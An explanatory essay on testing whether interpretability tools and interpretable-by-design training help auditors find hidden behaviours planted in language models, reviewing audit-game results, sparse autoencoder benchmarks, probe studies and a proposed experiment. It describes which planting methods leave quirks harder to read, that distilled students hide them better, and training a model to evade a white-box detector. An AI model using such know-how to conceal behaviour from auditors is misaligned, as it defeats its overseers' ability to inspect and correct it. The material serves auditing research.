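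One quirk was to mention submarines in military discussions. The table shows how often five versions did this and how readable the quirk was when the researchers applied the logit lens to the *difference* in last-layer activations between the trained model and its predecessor. The readability score is the average total probability of quirk-related tokens among the 100 most probable tokens at each position.

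| How the model learned the quirk | Mentions submarines | Readability (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, within normal training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Preferences afterwards, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Preferences afterwards, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Demonstrations afterwards, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Demonstrations afterwards, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.687 |

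In preference training, the model learns to favour one of two answers. The first version learned the quirk from a small share of the preference data in its normal training, which Szablewski and colleagues consider the most realistic method. It mentioned submarines most often, but its readability was only a twentieth of the last version's. Any claim based on the last version alone would greatly overstate how well the logit lens works.

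Quirks were also harder to identify in "student" models that Szablewski and colleagues trained on the outputs of models that already had them. With an activation oracle, the auditor identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the original models and 16.3% in students that showed it about as often. The researchers suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style, which leaves a detectable trace separate from the quirk. Students are trained only on the original model's normal writing, so they may not inherit that trace.

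Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on how well a quirk was hidden. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data also made little difference, but the researchers tested this on only one quirk, which was hard to read anyway.

Most of the successes depended on comparing the model with an earlier version of itself. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the five submarine models without this comparison, readability in the last layer was at most about 0.00001. Developers can often make such a comparison, but Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference model in which a behaviour is known to be absent. Sparse autoencoders did badly even with the comparison. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve models scored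 above the level expected from noise, and by a small margin.

The results come from small models with trivial quirks, and larger models may behave differently. But the results show how much the choice of planting method can affect an audit. If researchers planted a behaviour in an ordinary model and in one trained to be interpretable, a difference in readability could come from the planting as easily as from the interpretability training.

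### Behaviours that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may also be easier to find because it is foreign to the model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead studied behaviours that language models already had. Nobody knew the causes of these behaviours beforehand, so the researchers established them by changing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changed.

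In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(*max*, *min*) = floor(random × *max*) + *min*

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The call randomNum(10, 2) can return any whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, claiming for example that the results run from 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the two parameters *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names had misled the model.

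An AI agent ran thousands of such investigations, most on real conversations between users and chatbots. Each experiment became a prediction question about whether an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The answer is yes if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed by at most 15. The researchers excluded cases in between.

A second language model, the predictor, then answered these questions. It saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use a tool that reads the target's activations. One such tool was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. The table covers 1,294 questions about Gemma and gives the probability that the predictor ranks a random yes case above a random no case, so guessing would score 0.5.

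| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly harmed Gemini's predictions. Neither more tool calls nor an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings made a difference. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

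The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but seldom indicated that one caused the other, which was the information needed to answer the question. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder on 479 questions where the edit mattered, and found an explicit statement of the cause in only 3. Looser hints were common, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already see in the conversation.

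Sometimes the hints were misleading. In one example, a user asked about the goals of Twitch streamers without naming one, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had recalled a well-known name and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

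Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with audit games. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as something out of place. If a model has learned to conceal a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for active concepts that nothing in the conversation mentions. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually part of the prompt, where it does not stand out. The auditor then has to learn how the model *used* it, which is also what most of the tools in *Pando* failed to show.

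The negative result does not count against steering, ablation or circuits, because the predictors could only read activations. They could not change them because that would have come close to running the experiment itself. The questions also covered only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, and an auditor can test those by making the edit. White-box tools would be most valuable where no such experiment exists, for example when a model may have recognised that it was being tested without writing this down. Failure on the easier questions makes failure on the harder ones more likely but does not prove it.

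Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas that auditors can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for likely causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and usually in all of them. The auditor could probably have had the same idea without the tool in these cases, though four is a small sample.

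### Training models to be easier to audit

These studies compare tools, ways of planting a behaviour, or both. They use versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen, none of which has sparse weights, a concept bottleneck or another feature meant to make its internals easier to understand. A low success rate for white-box tools on these models is therefore not evidence against interpretability training. Supporters of such training could even cite the low rate as a reason to change the models instead of the tools.

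An experiment by Karvonen and colleagues comes closer to testing such a change. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Both models improved considerably, including on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. On new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had seen only the conversation.

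To test whether the models had learned to report on their own internal processes, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. The training had taught the models what Qwen or Llama tends to do, which another model could learn equally well. This could still be useful to an auditor, but it is not evidence that the model's internals became easier to understand.

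An audit game would test whether auditors can find a planted behaviour in a model that is interpretable by design, which the model's usual scores leave open. In Steerling-8B, the behaviour might activate a suitably named concept, which an auditor could spot at once. But it might also pass through the unnamed units or the remainder, and the named concepts would then look normal. Weight-sparse models are harder to test this way, because those of Gao and colleagues are small and write simple Python, so most AuditBench behaviours would make no sense in them. Steerling-8B can follow instructions and is several times larger than the models that Szablewski and colleagues used, so researchers could plant at least simple quirks in it.

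## How a training method could be tested for use in safety audits

Audit games with models built to be interpretable would take a lot of resources. AuditBench took 896 audits for each set of tools, and comparing training methods would also mean training several models with each method. Measuring circuit size or explanation scores would take far fewer resources, but relying on those measures requires evidence that models with better scores are easier to audit. The most relevant evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which researchers have scored in many different ways.

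### Cheap scores and practical results

People who propose a new way to train autoencoders usually report how well theirs reconstructs a model's activations with a given number of active features. One common score measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activations of one layer:

loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*) / (*L*₀ − *L*ₘ)

Here *L*ₘ is the model's normal loss, *L* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and *L*₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the loss recovered is 7.6/8.0, or 0.95. An autoencoder with unlimited features could score perfectly without explaining anything, by using a separate feature for every activation.

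In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct activations better also do better on other measures. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two language models and scored them on eight metrics, including how well the features separate concepts and how well they can be used to remove a model's knowledge of biology. They found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores on the other metrics. The Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of detail, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but led on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity.

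As the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and explanation scores generally improved, but most designs became worse at separating concepts. One known problem is feature absorption, where more specific features replace a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words that start with S may be active on only 95% of them. The description "words that start with S" would still score well, but anyone relying on the feature would miss one in twenty of those words.

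The more practical metrics also need checking. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's metrics and advises against using two, including spurious correlation removal. For this metric, researchers train a probe on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and then switch off the features most associated with gender. If those features isolate gender, the probe should judge profession more accurately. But when Chanin switched off 500 features, the score fell as the autoencoder trained. Chanin also tested the metric on artificial activations that combined known features, which allowed a comparison with an autoencoder that was correct by construction. With ten features switched off, that autoencoder scored below 11 of 35 trained ones.

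Spurious correlation removal was one of Matryoshka's best metrics, so part of the evidence for that design is weaker than it seemed. The evidence for its lead in changing one fact without changing others is more reliable, because that score barely changed when Chanin repeated the test with other random seeds.

Chanin also measured how much the metrics agree, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two metrics put the autoencoders in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders and 0.08 for four variants of the same design. On many metrics, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds. Scores that are quick to compute may be good enough to tell a very sparse network from a dense one, but they are a poor way to choose between two similar training methods.

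SAEBench compares ways of training autoencoders, but not ways of training the models that autoencoders are used to explain. To find out whether circuit size predicts success in audits, researchers would have to train models with many methods, measure their circuits, audit them all, and compare how the methods rank on circuit size and audit success. With six methods, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and with ten methods about 0.65. Until someone does this, a good score on a measure that is quicker than an audit is a reason to run an audit but can't replace it.

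### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, a task that people outside interpretability research care about. An ordinary linear probe can rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. Smith and colleagues expected a probe that used only a few interpretable features to avoid this and therefore do better on unfamiliar requests.

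They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some test prompts contained new jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Others looked harmful but were not, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best single autoencoder feature could not properly separate even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features did well on the training prompts and on new prompts of the same kind, but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

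Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Someone who tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction kept nearly all the relevant information.

The autoencoder helped the team find a mistake in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this mistake also helped the ordinary probe, so the final comparison understates the autoencoder's contribution. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without autoencoders could expose such problems about equally well.

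These results and similar ones from other groups led the DeepMind team to give autoencoder research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders are useless, and they are unsure why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly.

The comparison with linear probes is also less relevant when an auditor is searching for an unknown behaviour, because a probe needs labelled examples of the problem and the auditor has none. Interpretable features could still help in that search, which is a reason to test them in audits directly.

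### Proposals for better evidence

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and attractive pictures. They show how to turn a vague hypothesis about neurons into a strong one in four steps. The table applies the same steps to a training method M.

| Strength | Claim | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | M makes models transparent. | No result could contradict it. |
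| Weak | Models trained with M contain readable neurons. | Ordinary models may contain as many. |
| Average | Auditors find hidden behaviours more often in models trained with M. | The internals may have nothing to do with it. |
| Strong | White-box tools raise auditors' success by at least five points more in models trained with M than in equally capable ordinary models. If M only makes behaviours more visible in conversation, success will rise equally with and without the tools. | It includes a rival explanation and a result that would support it. |

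Leavitt and Morcos also describe testing an assumption about interpretability by changing how networks were trained. Many researchers had studied neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. In earlier work, the two had added a penalty on this selectivity to the loss and found that networks performed about as well without the selectivity, and sometimes better. A training method that made neurons more selective would make them easier to label, but the labels might describe something the network does not need.

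The five-point threshold in the strong claim only helps if the researchers choose it before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for fixing numerical pass marks in advance so that researchers cannot quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their main example is a translation model that has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. Suppose all the doctors in its training data are men, all the men are doctors, and one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron could stand for "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or for "male", which would not. Both readings fit the training data perfectly and differ only in their predictions for other sentences, such as those about men who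 are not doctors.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. They consider concept bottlenecks falsifiable and perhaps reproducible, but not predictive. These ratings are their judgements, not experimental results, and an individual method can do better than its family's rating. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict how a weight-sparse model would fail, and the model failed that way.

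A claim can meet all three standards and still be useless to an auditor. Casper argued in 2023 that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites this argument and proposes judging interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible. The paper objects to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with one another. A method should instead compete with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and finetuning. Its results should hold across seeds and models, and an intervention should change its target without damaging other abilities.

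### The case for research without immediate use

Some researchers, including David Bau in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), think that demanding practical results too early would stop useful science. His argument, as Orgad and colleagues summarise it, is that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights. They agree that exploratory work is valuable and ask only that researchers track whether it leads to practical results.

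*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes a compromise in which researchers may follow their curiosity but should check what they learn on a "proxy task", a concrete test that tracks progress towards the real goal. One of its examples is an audit game in which researchers try to work out the hidden goal of a model organism.

Bau's argument is a good defence of studying weight-sparse models or new loss functions before anyone knows what they are for, but it does not support relying on the resulting models in an audit. A developer who cites interpretability training as a reason to release a model needs to run the audit test, though researchers can reasonably skip it if they claim only to have learned something about how networks compute.

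### An experiment with two kinds of model

These proposals, together with the problems found in earlier audit games, suggest the following experiment:

1. Train several pairs of models, each pair with its own seed. One model in each pair gets ordinary training and the other gets the new method. Match the two on general ability and on any skills that the planted behaviours require.
2. Have a separate team plant the same behaviours in both models by more than one method, and adjust the training until both models show each behaviour equally often.
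3. Give all the auditors the same time and the best black-box tools. Give half of them white-box tools as well, using the best available for each kind of model.
4. Include models with no planted behaviour, and have someone who does not know which model is which score the auditors' reports.

The second step requires checking how often the behaviour appears, both when it should and in unrelated conversations, and how easy it is to guess from ordinary outputs. Szablewski and colleagues found that their quirks appeared in unrelated conversations 0.14% of the time on average. They also tested whether a language model could guess the quirk from ordinary outputs, and left some of the submarine models out of their main results because the quirk was too easy to guess. In the experiment proposed here, the auditors without white-box tools would directly measure how easy the behaviour is to guess.

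The table gives invented success rates.

| Model | Black-box tools only | White-box tools as well | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | 40% | 5 points |
| New training | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Difference | 15 points | 22 points | 7 points |

If a paper reported only the audits with white-box tools, readers would credit the new training with an improvement of 22 points. But auditors who never looked inside the models already did 15 points better on the new one, perhaps because it talks more openly about what it does. Only the other 7 points are an extra benefit from reading its internals:

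(62 − 50) − (40 − 35) = 7

The 15 points may still help a developer who wants a model that is easy to audit, but they are not evidence that the model's internals are more readable. A simpler change in training might achieve the same result.

The result also depends on how hard the behaviours are to find. If auditors with black-box tools had succeeded 95% of the time, white-box tools could have added at most five percentage points. In the example, white-box tools reduce failures by about 8% on the ordinary model (from 65% to 60%) and by 24% on the new one (from 50% to 38%), so the different starting points do not explain the larger improvement on the new model.

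### Why 224 audits are not 224 independent tests

Suppose the experiment audits each of 14 behaviours 16 times in each condition, so that each success rate in the table is based on 224 audits. If the audits were independent, the margin of error on a rate of 50% would be about 6.5 percentage points.

However, repeated audits of one behaviour tend to have the same result. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, with chat alone, the auditor in AuditBench found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but found deference to users in only 17 of 64. Another 16 audits of the animal-welfare models would add almost nothing to what we know about finding other behaviours. If auditors always found some behaviours and never found others, 224 audits would count as only 14 independent tests. If the correlation between audits of the same behaviour were 0.5, the correction used for studies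 with people would give 224/8.5, or about 26 independent tests, and a margin of about 19 points.

Researchers should calculate the extra gain separately for each of the 14 behaviours and use those numbers as their data. This makes the comparison between models more precise, because the same behaviours appear in all four conditions and a behaviour that is hard in one is likely to be hard in the others.

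Even so, 14 behaviours are probably too few. Suppose that the true extra gain varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that chance variation among the 16 audits in each condition adds 20 points. Together they give √(15² + 20²), or 25 points. Detecting an average extra gain of 7 points, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, then takes about

7.84 × (25/7)² = 100 behaviours

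Four times as many audits would halve the chance variation to 10 points and reduce the number of behaviours needed to 52. With unlimited audits, the test would still need 36.

The study also needs several pairs of models, trained from different seeds. A study with one pair can show only that one model was easier to audit than another. If the extra gain varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 5 points, three pairs leave a margin of error of about 12 points, however many behaviours the researchers use. It takes five pairs to bring the margin below 7 points.

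### Behaviours that the developers do not know

Developers who know which behaviours will appear in the test can prepare for them, even without meaning to. AuditBench also used six of its 14 behaviours to develop the tools, which left eight that the tools had never been tuned on. The problem is worse for a model with named concepts. If Steerling-8B's developers knew that a test would involve loyalty to Russia, they could include it in the model's list of concepts.

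An independent team should therefore choose which behaviours to plant after the developers have finished the model, and some of these behaviours should match no named concept. Behaviours that arose without planting, like Gemma's mistakes about misleading parameter names, would be more realistic still. But the two models may not develop the same ones, so it would be hard to ensure that the behaviours are equally strong in both.

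### False alarms on clean models

A tool can raise the success rate by making auditors report more problems. Suppose white-box tools raise the share of planted behaviours found from 50% to 62%, but also raise the share of clean models reported as faulty from 10% to 25%. The difference between the two rates falls from 40 percentage points to 37, so the auditors are slightly worse at telling faulty models from clean ones.

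The clean models should go through the same amount of extra training as the others, on harmless data. Otherwise auditors might learn to recognise recent training instead of the behaviour. Auditors should also be free to report that they found nothing, which AuditBench did not allow. Since a supposedly clean model can have faults, someone should check each apparent false alarm by testing whether the model behaves as reported.

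### Readability after further training

After a model's main training, developers usually teach it to follow instructions, reward it for solving tasks and adapt it for particular customers before releasing it. Any of these steps could make its internals harder to read. In Steerling-8B, the overlap between the named and unnamed parts nearly doubled during instruction training. A weight-sparse network would stay sparse only if later training kept the same limit on its weights.

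Auditors should examine the finished model, and the behaviour they look for should arise during later training, as an accidental fault could. The stage at which it arises matters because Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks from normal training were often harder to read than quirks added afterwards.

Researchers could make the test stricter by rewarding a model for a harmful behaviour while penalising any sign of it that the white-box tool detects. If the tool then helps no more than it does with the ordinary model, the training method's advantage holds only when the model hasn't been trained to evade the tool.

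### The part that remains unexplained

An auditor can find a fault in a partly explained model, but needs to know what the unexplained part does before concluding that the model has no such fault. Orgad and colleagues describe verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms as a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public.

Average scores can make the unexplained part look smaller than it is. Smith and colleagues point out that explanation scores usually give every feature the same weight, however often it is active. Imagine an autoencoder with 9,900 rare features that have perfect descriptions and 100 features that nobody can interpret. 99% of its features are interpretable, but if a typical token activates 5 of the rare features and 50 of the uninterpretable ones, only about 9% of the active features are interpretable. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also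 reporting a score that weights each feature by how often it is active.

Named concepts may account for most of a model's ordinary predictions but still miss a behaviour that seldom occurs. A more direct test is to plant a behaviour, switch off the part of the model that the concepts don't explain, and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the behaviour depends on something the auditors could not read. Researchers could also design planted behaviours to use the unexplained part and measure how often auditors find them.

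### Methods that cannot reach the largest models

Most of these tests would have to start with small models, and the results might not hold for larger ones. In SAEBench, the Matryoshka design's advantage in removing spurious correlations appeared in Gemma 2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less well. A method that fails on a small model may therefore work on a larger one, and the opposite could also happen. Researchers should repeat the experiment at several model sizes. If the extra gain fell from 12 points to 9 and then to 6 as the models grew, they would have little reason to expect much benefit in frontier models.

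Weight-sparse transformers take too much computing power to train at that scale, and Gao and colleagues hope to use them to learn about dense models instead. Testing this use requires a different comparison, in which every auditor examines the same ordinary model. One group also gets a sparse model trained to correspond to it, while another gets an equal amount of computing power for extra black-box tests. If the auditors with the extra tests find as many hidden behaviours, the sparse model has not helped with the audit, even if it is easy to read.
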